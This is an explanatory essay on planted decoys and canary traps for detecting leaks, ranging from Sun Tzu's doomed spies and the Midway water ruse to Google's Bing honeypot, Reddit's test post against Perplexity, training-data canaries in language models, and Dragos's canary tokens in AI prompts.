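# Doomed spies and planted decoys: testing whether an AI system leaks

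## Sun Tzu's doomed spy and the later canary trap

A decoy is information that its owner invents or marks and then plants, so that its later appearance shows how someone has used it. Mapmakers have drawn nonexistent streets to catch rivals who copy their maps. Firms that sell mailing lists include a few of their own addresses and check the mail sent there to see whether a customer has used the list more times than he paid for.

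The practice has spread to AI systems, especially language models. A language model is a program that learns to predict how a text continues from a very large body of text, called its training data. This ability lets it answer questions and hold a conversation. A publisher may suspect that a company trained a model on articles it had no right to use, and an employer may worry that a chatbot will repeat to strangers what staff type into it. Either can plant a false or unique statement and see where it appears.

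Planting a decoy statement is easier than drawing the right conclusion from it. If the decoy turns up, its owner has to consider how else it could have got there, and if it doesn't, how likely it was to turn up had there been a leak. Both questions are harder with a language model, because it can absorb what a text means and later restate it in entirely different words. Armies and intelligence services faced most of these difficulties long before computers, and their cases are simpler.

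### The five kinds of spy

Tradition credits *The Art of War*, a Chinese treatise on strategy, to a general of about the fifth century BC. Its thirteenth and last chapter is about spies. Lionel Giles, whose English translation of 1910 spells the general's name Sun Tzŭ, gives the five kinds as follows:

- Local spies are inhabitants of the enemy's country whom the general employs.
- Inward spies are officials of the enemy.
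- Converted spies are the enemy's own spies, whom the general has won over.
- Doomed spies are the general's own spies, who learn of something he has staged and report it to the enemy.
- Surviving spies are those who come back with news from the enemy's camp.

The doomed spy differs from the others on this list because his only use is to carry false information to the enemy. The general does something openly, for show, and lets his own spies find out about it. Tu Yu, one of the Chinese commentators whose notes Giles prints alongside Sun Tzŭ's text, adds that the spies must think they have discovered a real secret that was let slip by accident. The enemy then captures them, gets from them "an entirely false report", and prepares accordingly. The general does something quite different, and the enemy puts the spies to death. The general deceives his own spies first because a captured man who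 believes the story cannot reveal under questioning that it is false.

E. F. Calthrop's English translation of *The Art of War*, made two years before Giles's, leaves open whether the spy is deceived. In it, Sun Tzu's "death spies" go out "to misinform the enemy" and spread false reports through other spies already behind the enemy's lines. These agents could be paid liars. The Chinese is terse enough to allow some doubt. In the chapter *The Use of Spies*, Sun Tzu wrote roughly that one stages false matters outside, lets one's own spies know of them, and they pass to the enemy. This doesn't settle whether the spies believe what they have learned. Tu Yu took it to mean that they do, and Giles thought his reading the best one.

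Some of the historical examples in the notes to Sun Tzŭ fit the definition poorly. The commentator Ho Shih mentions prisoners whom the general Pan Ch'ao released during a campaign against Yarkand, but they were not his spies. Ho Shih also names T'ang Chien, an envoy whom the emperor T'ai Tsung sent in 630 AD to make the Turkish ruler Chieh-li feel safe until the general Li Ching could attack. Another commentator, Chang Yu, says the Turks killed T'ang Chien in revenge, but Giles found accounts in both official histories of the dynasty that T'ang Chien escaped and lived until 656.

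It is doubtful whether anyone planned T'ang Chien's role. Erkoç (2017), in *The Impact of General Li Jing's Military Thought*, reviews the Chinese records of the campaign, where the envoy is Tang Jian in modern spelling and the general is Li Jing. The Turkish ruler had lost a city and offered to submit, mainly to gain time until he could flee north in spring. The Chinese court sent Tang Jian to negotiate. Li Jing and a fellow commander then reasoned that the Turks might have neglected their defences while the envoys were with them, and they attacked the camp. In an old book of dialogues between the emperor and Li Jing, the emperor says he suspects the general used Tang Jian as an "expendable spy", which translates the same Chinese term as "doomed spy". Li Jing denies it, saying he had expected the talks to fail and took the opportunity. Erkoç notes, however, that Li Jing disliked Tang Jian,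 according to Li Jing's biographies. Ho Shih says the emperor devised the deception, but if the dialogue is genuine, the emperor was asking Li Jing about it afterwards. Some scholars consider the dialogues a forgery, though Erkoç thinks they are mostly authentic.

Giles preferred the example of Li I-chi, whom the King of Han sent to open peace talks with the state of Ch'i in 203 BC. The Han general Han Hsin then attacked Ch'i without warning, and the king of Ch'i took Li I-chi for a traitor and ordered him boiled alive. Li I-chi may well have offered peace in good faith, which would make him a doomed spy in Tu Yu's sense even if nobody intended it.

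### Why the doomed spy needs the converted spy

A false story works only if the enemy is inclined to believe it, which a general cannot easily judge from his own side. Sun Tzŭ therefore makes the doomed spy depend on converted spies, enemy agents whom the general seeks out, bribes, and houses in comfort. They can tell him which inhabitants are greedy and which officials are corrupt, and so whom he can recruit as local and inward spies. They can also tell him what false information to give the doomed spy because, as Chang Yu explains, the converted spy "knows how the enemy can best be deceived". In Calthrop's more direct wording, the general constructs the story with the converted spy's help.

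A case from 260 BC in Giles's notes shows why such knowledge is valuable. Spies of the King of Chao had secretly gone over to Fan Chu, who served the rival state of Ch'in. They told their king that Ch'in feared only Chao Kua, a conceited student of war whose father had warned against giving him an army. The king, already impatient with his cautious commander, appointed Chao Kua instead. Fan Chu knew the lie had worked when the new commander marched out against him, and Ch'in's troops destroyed Chao Kua's army.

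Sullivan (2018), a former US Army officer who specialised in China, objects in *Sun Tzu on Espionage* that the whole arrangement depends on a person who has already betrayed one employer, and that nobody checks that person's reports before they reach the commander. He also finds the classification muddled, since three of the kinds are defined by where the spy comes from and two by what the general does with him. The oldest surviving copy of the chapter mentions a strategist who dates at least that version to 284 BC or later, a time when high officials changed sides. Sullivan half seriously suggests that the chapter served as an advertisement for such defectors. That is a guess, but his complaint about checking is sound, because a general who knows the enemy only through one turned agent depends on that agent both for the lie and for news of how the enemy received it.

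Sun Tzŭ uses the doomed spy to deceive the enemy. The general assumes the spy's report will reach the enemy and wants the enemy to act on it. The chapter also covers leaks. If a spy lets a secret out too early, Sun Tzŭ would kill both the spy and the person he told, and the commentator Ch'en Hao explains that the listener is killed to "stop his mouth". But Sun Tzŭ gives no method for discovering which spy talked, only the advice that it takes "subtle ingenuity of mind" to be certain of what spies report, and he never uses a falsehood to find a leaker. The canary trap, which came much later, does. The person who sets it cares little about what the receiver believes and watches for whether the falsehood comes back, and in what form.

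### The water signal at Midway

An American ruse of 1942 has elements of both the doomed spy and the canary trap. That spring, American codebreakers could read parts of JN-25, the Japanese navy's operational code, and saw preparations for an attack on a place the Japanese called "AF". According to Weadon's *The Battle of Midway*, Joseph Rochefort, who ran the codebreaking station at Pearl Harbor, and Edwin Layton, the fleet's intelligence officer, believed AF was Midway, an American base in the Pacific, partly because the Japanese had given other places in the Hawaiian Islands labels that began with A. Some people in Washington disagreed. Parker's *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway* lists their alternatives, which he calls bizarre: Samoa, the American west coast, and Hawaii itself.

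In mid-May Rochefort asked his colleague Jasper Holmes how they might settle it. Holmes knew about Midway's water supply from his time at the University of Hawaii, and he knew an undersea cable still joined the island to Oahu. He proposed that headquarters use the cable, which the Japanese could not monitor, to order Midway to broadcast a false, unencrypted report that its evaporator, the plant that makes fresh water, had broken down. On 22 May Allied codebreakers in Melbourne circulated an intercepted Japanese intelligence report that the air unit at AF had told its headquarters it had "only enough water for two weeks". According to Parker this ended the argument, although he found no reply from the doubters in the surviving records.

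The evidence is better for the intercept, whose text survives, than for the order to Midway. Parker had searched the Pacific Fleet's message files and war diary for May 1942 without finding the order, and had written in an earlier book that no direct evidence of the ruse existed. Donald Showers, a retired admiral, then wrote to him. As a young ensign, Showers had sat at the next desk and heard Holmes make the proposal. Holmes also told the story in a book. The two men disagree about whose desk the conversation took place at, as honest witnesses might after several decades.

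The codebreakers counted on the Japanese listening rather than testing for it, and one of them predicted that the Japanese station on Wake Island would pick up the broadcast. They needed to learn what a label meant, and the planted statement made the Japanese write that label next to a fact that could only have come from Midway. The water shortage was still recognizable in the intercepted message, although the original wording was lost when a Japanese listener turned the broadcast into a report, a clerk put the report into code, and the Allies turned it back into English.

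If no such report had turned up, the Americans could have concluded very little. Wake might have missed the broadcast, Tokyo might have thought it too trivial to pass on, or the codebreakers might have failed to read Tokyo's message. Weadon says they could read 10% to 15% of JN-25 before the attack on Pearl Harbor. By May they were reading more, but far from all of it.

### Clancy's trap and its arithmetic

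In a canary trap, the owner of a document gives each suspect a different version, so that a leaked version identifies its source. The name comes from Tom Clancy's 1987 novel *Patriot Games*, but the method is older. In *Spycatcher*, published the same year, Peter Wright, a former officer of the British security service MI5, described it as a routine practice that the service called a barium meal, after the drink that makes a patient's gut show up on an X-ray.

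Clancy's hero, Jack Ryan, explains how he built his canary trap. He wrote six versions of each of several summary paragraphs in a secret paper, and gave every numbered copy a different mixture. There are 96 copies and, he says, over a thousand possible mixtures, which fits a paper with four such paragraphs (6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296). He made the paragraphs lurid to tempt a reporter to quote them. If a newspaper prints something from two or three of them, Ryan believes he will know which copy it came from.

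With two he is wrong. Two paragraphs in six versions each give 36 combinations, too few to tell 96 copies apart.

| Paragraphs quoted | Possible combinations | Copies that fit, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | 36 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 216 | 1, if Ryan chose the mixtures with care |
| 4 | 1,296 | 1 |

(The last column assumes that he spread the versions evenly.) Narrowing 96 suspects to two or three is still useful, but those two or three then need to be investigated.

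Even three quoted paragraphs may not identify the copy unless Ryan plans the combinations. If he mixed the versions at random and only made sure that no two copies were identical, about 18 pairs of copies would still match in any given three paragraphs. He can prevent this by numbering the versions of each paragraph from 0 to 5 and choosing the version of the fourth so that the four numbers add up to a multiple of six. Any three paragraphs then determine the fourth, so two different copies can never match in three places. The scheme allows 216 copies, more than twice what Ryan needs.

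This kind of trap depends on the reporter copying the exact words, so a journalist who paraphrases the document removes every mark. Ryan mentions a refinement, a thesaurus program that swaps synonyms until each copy is unique, but paraphrasing removes those marks too.

A decoy lasts longer when the owner varies the facts. In 2019 Coleen Rooney, the wife of an English footballer, suspected that one of the people who followed her private Instagram account was selling stories to *The Sun*. She posted invented stories and hid them from all but one follower's account. Details of them appeared in the paper. It made no difference how the journalists phrased them, as only that account had seen the stories. (Researchers have tried the same answer to paraphrase on language models, by planting invented facts in training data.)

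Rooney's accusation named an account, and strictly speaking a canary trap can't establish more than that. A match shows which copy leaked but not who passed it on, because people lend, lose and forward documents. In 2008 Elon Musk reportedly sent every Tesla employee a slightly different version of an email to catch a leaker. The company's general counsel, apparently unaware of the plan, forwarded his own version, which gave anyone who wanted to leak the email a safe copy.

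A larger case arose in the Canadian province of Alberta in the spring of 2026. Political parties there may receive the official list of voters, which covers about 2.9 million people. Elections Alberta, the agency that runs the province's elections, explained in *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026) that it adds features to each copy that identify the recipient. It could therefore tell that a copy used by an organisation called the Centurion Project had been issued to the Republican Party of Alberta. The agency obtained a court injunction three days after receiving credible information about this use. The judge ordered both the party and the Centurion Project to name everyone to whom they had given the list or any part of it, which the features in the copy could not reveal.

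The following day, in Elections Alberta's *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026), the agency's head, Gordon McClure, announced a second use for its marks. Staff would check all incoming petitions for the "seeded names" in the party's copy, and any petition that contained one would receive further scrutiny. This is a sensible level of response because a planted name among the signatures suggests that somebody filled in the sheet from the list, but doesn't show who did so or how many of the other signatures are genuine.

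### The four conditions

A decoy exposes a leak only under four conditions:

1. The decoy exists nowhere else, and nobody could guess it.
2. It survives the channel in recognisable form.
3. The receiver repeats it or uses it.
4. Its owner can see that use.

The channel is everything between the planting and the receiver's use, such as the reporter's notebook, the translator, and the editor who cuts the lurid paragraph. A receiver can also get a decoy intact and never act on it, as when a foreign intelligence service simply files a stolen paper. Owners will never observe some other uses. Elections Alberta sees every petition because petitions come to its office, but if a violent man looked up a former partner's address in the leaked list, the seeded names would not reveal it. The agency had already heard from survivors of domestic violence who feared that their information was out.

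How strongly a decoy's appearance indicates a leak depends on its uniqueness. If a second American base had complained of a water shortage by radio in the same week, the Melbourne intercept could have referred to either base. Silence is evidence against a leak only to the extent that survival, use and visibility are likely, because a real leak leaves no trace if any one of them fails. The chance that a leak reveals the decoy is the product of their three probabilities. If each has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, a leak reveals the decoy 51% of the time. If each has a 37% chance, the figure is 5%.

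### What silence proves

Suppose an owner thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody is leaking his documents. He plants a decoy, waits, and sees no sign that it has leaked. How much should that reassure him?

If 2,000 owners are in the same position and 5% of them have a leak, there are 100 leaks. If a leak reveals the decoy half the time, 50 leaks come to light and 50 stay hidden. Of the 1,950 owners who see nothing, 50 have a leak, or about 2.6%, which is roughly half the initial 5%. But if a leak reveals the decoy only one time in twenty, 95 of the 1,995 owners who see nothing have a leak, or about 4.8%, so an owner who sees nothing has learned very little.

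Let p be the chance of a leak, as estimated before the test, and d the chance that a leak would reveal the decoy. If the decoy does not surface, the chance of a leak is p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p). The main difficulty is estimating d, which owners seldom know and are tempted to set too high. The Alberta petitions show how low d can be. Suppose, for illustration, that the party's copy held 100 seeded names among its 2.9 million entries, and that somebody forged 1,000 signatures by picking names from it at random. The chance of picking at least one seeded name is about 3%. With 10,000 forged signatures, it is 29%. In either case, a petition free of seeded names would be weak evidence of honesty.

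Using more decoys helps if they succeed or fail independently. Fourteen independent decoys that each have a one-in-twenty chance of surfacing give about the same assurance as a single decoy with an even chance. But decoys are often not independent. For example, a reporter who always paraphrases will paraphrase all fourteen.

A decoy can be strong evidence of a leak when it appears, even if its absence gives almost no reassurance. Suppose the same poor decoy, which a leak reveals only one time in twenty, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning up without a leak, through coincidence or a lucky guess. If it does turn up, the chance of a leak rises from 5% to about 72%. If the decoy is so peculiar that the chance of coincidence is one in a million, the chance of a leak rises above 99.9%.

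### When the reader is a language model

Training gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers in a language model so that the model predicts the training data better. It does not store each document as a separate record. How much of each document remains afterwards varies a great deal, and this changes what it means for a receiver to "repeat" a decoy.

Suppose somebody invents a lighthouse and plants the sentence "The Ostrey lighthouse has 212 steps" in a model's training data. Given the first few words, the model may complete the sentence exactly. This is memorisation, which means the model has stored the text closely enough to reproduce it, or at least to give it an unusually high probability. Alternatively, the model may never produce the sentence but tell a user who asks about the climb that it takes a little over two hundred stairs to reach the lamp at Ostrey. This is generalisation,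 which means the model has learned a pattern or fact that it can apply or restate in wording it never saw. In Clancy's canary trap, memorisation is like a reporter quoting the leaked document word for word, while generalisation is like a reporter paraphrasing it. Many models do both, with different texts.

A canary is a unique piece of text that someone puts into data to find out whether a model has trained on it or will reveal it. Unlike a canary trap, it need not involve different versions for different suspects. The simplest canary is a random string of letters and digits. It has no meaning to paraphrase, and nobody will produce a long one by accident, so a model that reproduces it must have got it from somewhere.

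The owner does not always have to wait for the model to write the string out. If the owner can see the probabilities that the model gives to each piece of a text, they can calculate its perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely continuations. Ordinary prose scores low because each word helps predict the next. A string of random letters scores about 26 per letter with a model that was not trained on it, which is no better than guessing letters at random. If the model has memorised the string and gives each letter a probability of 90%, the score falls to about 1.1, and the owner can detect that drop.

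A random string is good evidence because it is so unusual, but this also makes it easy to spot. Companies clean their training data before they use it, and a filter that removes high-perplexity text will remove the canary too. The company may still have copied every other page the owner wrote, but the owner will see no sign of it.

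## Planted web pages: Google and Bing in 2011, Reddit and Perplexity in 2025

The owner of a decoy can put it on a web page and see whether another company's service shows it to users, so a decoy can be useful even if it never enters a model's training data. Google set such a trap for Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in December 2010 and made the result public the following February. In October 2025 the discussion site Reddit described a similar trap in a lawsuit against Perplexity, a company whose "answer engine" searches the web and writes a reply to the user's question. Both decoys turned up where their owners expected them, and most of the argument since has been about how to interpret that.

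### A hundred nonsense searches

According to Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results*, Google's engineers became suspicious in about May 2010, when they noticed that Bing was returning unusually good results for rare misspellings. For "torsoraphy", Google corrected the spelling to "tarsorrhaphy", an eyelid operation, and listed Wikipedia's page on the operation first. Bing listed the same page first without correcting the spelling. In October Google also found that the two engines' top ten results overlapped much more than in the preceding months.

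This was weak evidence, because two good search engines ought to agree often. Google needed searches on which they had no honest reason to agree, so its engineers made some:

1. They invented about 100 search terms that hardly anyone would ever type, such as "hiybbprqag" and "mbzrxpgjys". Before the test, both engines found nothing for most of these terms and a few poor matches for the rest.
2. They wrote temporary code that put a real but unrelated web page at the top of Google's results for each term.
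3. From 17 December about 20 engineers searched Google for the terms on laptops at home and clicked on the top result. They used Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, and switched on two features that Google suspected of sending data to Microsoft: the Bing toolbar and Suggested Sites, which recommends pages to visit.
4. They looked for the same pairs of term and page on Bing.

By 31 December some of the pairs had appeared there. The total was between seven and nine, depending on when Google checked.

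Coincidence can't explain seven matches, because Bing would have had to pick the same irrelevant page as Google, out of all the pages on the web, for each of seven meaningless words. But more than nine in ten of the decoys never appeared in Bing's results, although the engineers had treated them all alike and data was clearly reaching Bing. Google told Search Engine Land that it did not know why. Perhaps Bing ignored terms that too few people had searched for, or needed more than two weeks to process them.

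Suppose each term had an independent 8% chance of appearing, and Google initially thought it equally likely that Bing was or wasn't using such data. The table shows what Google could have concluded if none of the terms had appeared.

| Terms planted | Chance that none appears, if Bing uses the data | Chance that Bing uses the data, after none appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 48% |
| 10 | 43% | 30% |
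| 36 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 0.02% |

With a single term, Google would most likely have seen nothing and learned almost nothing from it. The last row is too optimistic if the terms were not independent, for example because Bing ignored terms that few people searched for. Google also got the 8% rate under conditions it had arranged to help the decoys, with the suspected features on and staff clicking on the right links, so somebody who plants a page and simply waits should expect a lower rate.

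### Whether Bing copied

Microsoft did not deny that it used data from people's browsers. In its first statement, reprinted in Consumerist's *Google: Bing Steals Our Results* (2011), it described the toolbar as a source of "clickstream data", a record of the pages people visit and the links they follow. Microsoft wrote that this was one signal among many and that Google's experiment looked like a trick to confuse such signals. In a second statement, it said, "We do not copy Google's results." According to eWeek's *Microsoft Bing VP Denies Copying Google Search Results*, Bing vice-president Harry Shum said Bing used more than 1,000 signals and features, and he dismissed the matches as outliers.

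The account of the browser data fits the test well. The address of a search results page usually contains the search term. Microsoft told users in its privacy policy for Suggested Sites that the browser sent it the addresses of the pages they visited, and that these might include search terms. If a browser reports a Google search for "hiybbprqag" and then a visit to an unrelated page, Bing can connect the two without any Microsoft computer reading Google's results. "Outliers" is also a fair description of seven to nine terms in a hundred, as long as it doesn't mean accidents.

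The test proved that Google's choice of page became Bing's for a handful of terms, but it gave no evidence that Microsoft collected Google's results pages and reproduced them. Whether Bing copied Google depends on which of these "copying" means, and more decoys of the same kind would not have settled that. Amit Singhal, who ran Google's ranking, had the first meaning in mind when he compared Bing to a marathon runner who rides on a rival's back and jumps off just before the finish.

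The test also made Bing look more dependent on Google than it may have been. The engineers were told to click on the top result, so their clicks reflected only Google's ranking. An ordinary user who skips two results and clicks on the third adds their own judgement, and Microsoft could reasonably say that it was learning from that user. Bing also had no other signals for "hiybbprqag", whereas for an ordinary search it had plenty, such as the words on a page and the links to it.

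Microsoft claimed that Bing learned from browsing in general. Google could have tested this by planting the same sort of nonsense pairs on other sites with a search box, such as a bookshop or a library catalogue, and having its staff click on those too. If Bing had picked up these pairs as readily, that would have supported Microsoft's claim, whereas picking up only Google's would have cast doubt on it. Google could also have switched off the two browser features on some of the laptops. As it was, Singhal could only conclude that Bing used "some combination" of them, according to Expert Reviews' *Google says Microsoft Bing copies its search results*.

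### Reddit's marked bill

Reddit sells access to what its users write. Google and OpenAI pay for it, but Perplexity doesn't. In May 2024 Reddit demanded that Perplexity stop using its posts. Perplexity replied that it did not train AI models on them and would respect Reddit's robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states what crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, may fetch. Perplexity's answers then cited Reddit forty times as often, according to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), filed in a federal court in Manhattan on 22 October 2025.

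Reddit suspected that Perplexity was getting the posts from Google's results pages, which show excerpts of them. Google tries to keep bots off these pages with a system called SearchGuard, which gives each browser a challenge that a program would normally fail. Some companies make a business of getting past it. One of them, SerpApi, sells Google's results and listed Perplexity as a customer on its website. Reddit sued Perplexity along with SerpApi and two other companies in that business, Oxylabs and AWMProxy.

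To check its suspicion, Reddit had created what it called the digital equivalent of a marked bill. This was a test post that, by its account, only Google's search engine could crawl and that nobody could reach anywhere else on the internet. Within hours, Perplexity's answer engine produced the post's contents in reply to queries. Reddit concluded that there was only one way this could have happened: Perplexity, or one or more of the other defendants, had scraped the post from Google's results, and Perplexity had quickly added it to its answer engine. (To scrape a page is to copy it automatically.)

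The test relies on two separate claims, that the text existed nowhere else and that only Google could fetch the post. If Reddit has described the test correctly, the first claim makes it hard to dispute that the text's appearance shows Perplexity had obtained the post. The second claim is needed to show how Perplexity obtained it, but Reddit did not explain in its account of the test how it ensured that only Google could fetch the post.

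Reddit may have used robots.txt to limit the test post to Google's crawler. In a later filing in the case, SerpApi alleges that since July 2024 Reddit has given Google a version of the file that permits crawling and everyone else a version that forbids it. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*, reports that a consultancy, Merj, confirmed the difference that month with one of Google's testing tools. But robots.txt is a request, and a crawler can ignore it. Reddit cites a finding by the web security company Cloudflare that Perplexity used undeclared crawlers to get around such requests on other sites. If only robots.txt protected the test post, Perplexity might have taken it straight from Reddit, though it would also have had to get past Reddit's defences against bots. Reddit could rule this out if its server logs show that only Google's crawler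 requested the post.

The route matters because Reddit's main claim rests on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids bypassing technical barriers around copyrighted works, and the barrier here is SearchGuard. Someone who took the post directly from Reddit might have broken other rules, but would not have bypassed SearchGuard.

The test post also doesn't identify who did the scraping, which is why Reddit had to write "and/or". Reddit relies on other evidence for that. According to Google records that Reddit subpoenaed, the three scraping companies made about 3.1 billion automated visits to results pages with Reddit content in the first 13 days of July 2025, and SerpApi made about 1.8 billion of them. Together with SerpApi's customer list, these figures make SerpApi a plausible link between Google and Perplexity. Google could have tested this more directly with a canary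 trap, by showing each suspected scraper a slightly different excerpt of the post and checking which version Perplexity repeated.

### The defendants' answers and the case in late 2026

Perplexity first responded publicly that it does not train AI models on content and had accessed Reddit's data lawfully, according to eWeek's *Reddit Sues Perplexity for Data Scraping*. In a March 2026 brief asking the court to dismiss the case, Perplexity (2026) described the test-post incident as a single instance in which an answer included text "similar to" the post. It argued that even if the text had come from a scraped results page, somebody else had done the scraping, and the law punishes those who get past a barrier, not those who later use what was behind it.

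Reddit's lawyers stressed in the *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026) that the defendants "do not even attempt to deny" that they got around the barriers. The lack of a denial in the brief is not much of an admission, because at that stage a US court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law. A defendant therefore has little reason to contest the facts.

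On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the copyright-barrier claims proceed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he reasoned that SearchGuard could count as a barrier even though any human visitor can see the same results, much as a door with facial recognition can open for residents and stay shut for others. Perplexity could be directly liable because Reddit alleged that it ran the searches itself with SerpApi's tool. He dismissed a claim about technology for copying works and the claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment, but let a conspiracy claim proceed.

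SerpApi filed its answer on 28 August. It denies the substance of Reddit's accusations and has countersued, alleging that Reddit's arrangement with Google breaks antitrust law. By late 2026, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the judge had paused evidence-gathering on that counterclaim until he decides whether to dismiss it. He had also allowed part of the case against Oxylabs to go ahead and let Reddit proceed without AWMProxy, which Reddit had been unable to find. The court has not yet decided whether the test post travelled the way Reddit says it did.

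Google has had less success with its own suit against SerpApi in California, also over SearchGuard. A judge there dismissed part of it in July 2026 and the rest on 9 November, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Engelmayer had distinguished the July decision from Reddit's case because Reddit gave more detail about its licensing agreements. Neither judge's ruling depended on whether a decoy is good evidence.

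### Fetching a page and training on it

Nathan Barksdale, Perplexity's head of legal, blames the lawsuits against his company on a "technological misunderstanding", saying that people confuse a search engine with training a model (Bloomberg Law, *Perplexity AI Top Lawyer Bristles at Reddit, Amazon Litigation*, 2025). He has an interest in drawing that distinction, but it is real, and it makes Reddit's test much easier to interpret than most tests of AI systems.

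Perplexity's engine uses retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose someone puts up a web page about the invented lighthouse at Ostrey and its 212 steps, and a user asks the engine how many steps there are. The engine searches its index of web pages, picks a few that seem relevant, and gives a language model passages from them along with the question. The model writes an answer from these passages and links to the pages. It can answer "212" even if its training ended a year before the page existed, because the number is in the passages it was given. The model itself hasn't changed, and without the page it would have no more information about Ostrey than before.

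The decoy therefore skips the hardest step, which is being stored during training among billions of other documents. It reaches the model in more or less its original words, and although the model may paraphrase it, the link still leads back to the page. The owner can also check whether the engine uses the decoy by asking a question that only the decoy answers, as often as they like.

This makes a decoy's failure to appear somewhat more informative than it was for Google in 2011, but the test can still miss a leak. The engine may have the page but use other pages instead. If it works from Google's results pages, it gets only the excerpts that Google displays, so a decoy in the last paragraph of a long post may never reach it.

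The speed of the result in Reddit's case is good evidence that Perplexity fetched the post. Large models take weeks or months to train, and companies normally test them before release, so an answer containing a post only a few hours old almost certainly came from a search. When more time has passed, the page's owner can ask the same question with web search switched off, if the service allows it. If the answer disappears, it came from a fetched page, while an answer that stays suggests that the model learned it in training. Deleting the page is a slower test, because the engine may keep its own copy for a while. Reddit has a particular interest in how long the engine keeps that copy, since its users can delete their posts and may have written about their health or families believing that deletion works.

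Reddit's claim that Perplexity took the post and Perplexity's claim that it does not train on Reddit can therefore both be true. The test post doesn't show whether Perplexity trains on Reddit, because a company that fetches a page to answer a question would give the same answer whether or not it also kept a copy to train a later model.

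## Two million prompts with false secrets, July to November 2026

Reddit put its decoy on a web page and checked whether an AI service fetched it. Users of AI services can also put decoys in their prompts, the text they send to a language model, to find out whether anyone reads them along the way. HD Moore, chief research officer of the American security company Dragos, published the results of one such test on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). Since July, his team had sent about two million prompts containing false secrets to widely used AI services. When somebody used one of the secrets, the team could tell which prompt it came from. This led them to thefts at three companies, to sellers who were saving their customers' prompts, and to a Chinese AI lab whose systems opened links in the prompts.

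Dragos has a commercial interest in such findings. It sells network monitoring, protection for software supply chains and help after break-ins, and Moore used the article's full title to tell readers that their "AI supply chain needs canaries". But three companies that handle prompts have since published notices about their own incidents, which they had no commercial reason to invent.

### How the false secrets worked

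A canary token is a false credential or unique web link that alerts its owner when anyone uses it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, lists the kinds that Moore's team put in its prompts:

- Web links led to addresses that the researchers controlled, so they could see when somebody opened one and from where.
- Keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and storage, work like a user name and password for programs. The researchers' keys were valid, but the accounts behind them were empty.
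- Passwords and hostnames (the network names of computers) appeared to give access to private servers, which were in fact test machines.

Each prompt had its own link and its own credentials. If somebody later tries one of the keys, the researchers can look up which provider and model they sent it to, and whether they asked for it not to be stored. A single key identifies one prompt in two million, while Clancy's Jack Ryan needed several quoted paragraphs to identify one copy in 96.

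Canary tokens meet three of the four conditions for a good decoy unusually well. The secret part of an AWS key is 40 characters long, so nobody will guess it. A thief who wants to use the key won't paraphrase it, because a key with one wrong character doesn't work. The owner can see when a token is used, because that happens in his own account or on his own server. Whether tokens meet the fourth condition, that the receiver must use the decoy, depends on what the receiver wants. A thief looking for credentials will probably try a key, but one looking for business plans may not.

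The keys had to be valid because a thief drops a key that fails. If the key works, he explores the account, and the record of what he tries helps show his intentions.

The number of prompts matters because a leak may last only a few hours. Suppose a thief copies a provider's traffic for two hours in a month. If a researcher sends that provider one prompt a day, at a random time, there is about an 8% chance that one will fall in those two hours. If the researcher sends a prompt every ten minutes, some are certain to fall in that period.

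### Following a prompt through several companies

The company that runs a model for a customer is often not the one that developed it. Inference providers run models on their own computers and charge for the use. A customer can deal with a provider directly or go through a router such as OpenRouter, which passes each prompt to one of many providers. The provider may then pass the prompt on to a cheaper seller or to the lab that developed the model. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports Dragos's observation that every company in this chain can see the whole prompt and the whole answer.

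Many providers offer a setting called Zero Data Retention (ZDR), under which they don't routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. The setting applies only to the company that receives the request. If that company forwards the prompt to another, the protection depends on an agreement between the two companies that the customer has probably never seen.

A canary token therefore identifies the prompt and the company the researchers sent it to, but not which of the later companies leaked it. To find that out, the researchers needed to know the prompt's route, which embedded links and deliberate errors can help reveal. For example, some models accept a link to a picture, and the computer that handles the request has to download the picture, which reveals the computer's network address to whoever hosts the picture. A request with an impossible setting produces an error message,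 whose wording may come from the software of a company other than the one the customer is paying.

Moore's team traced about 2,000 routes. It found several hundred systems that it couldn't identify, and one seller that secretly added about 1,000 tokens of text to every prompt, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). (Tokens in this sense are the word fragments that a model processes and have nothing to do with canary tokens.)

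### Three breached providers

Attackers had broken into at least three inference providers, the first in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. Dragos has not named the providers.

The largest breach involved a couple of hundred AWS keys. The researchers had sent each key in one request, all to the same provider, during a few short periods in late October. The attacker took every request from those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before they reached a model. Moore's team concluded that the attacker was copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems. The conclusion is sound, because a thief who copied prompts at the model, or read a log of its answers, would not have had the rejected requests.

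*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports Dragos's view that the attacker was almost certainly also copying other customers' prompts at all three providers, because the providers processed the bait together with real requests. An attacker copying everything that came in could not take only the decoys. The researchers had no direct evidence of this, since real customers' passwords don't trigger alerts to Dragos.

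The attacker's behaviour rules out an innocent explanation. He tried some keys within hours. He then listed the accounts' file stores, searched the services where AWS customers keep passwords, and tried to add users so he could return. He also tried to create keys for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. AWS received tens of thousands of requests made with the stolen keys. On 1 November he started using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing computer defences, but only to check that keys he already held still worked.

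One attacker appears to have broken into two of the providers, because secrets from both were used on a single rented server. But two thieves could also have sold what they stole to the same buyer, and the tokens would have reported the same server.

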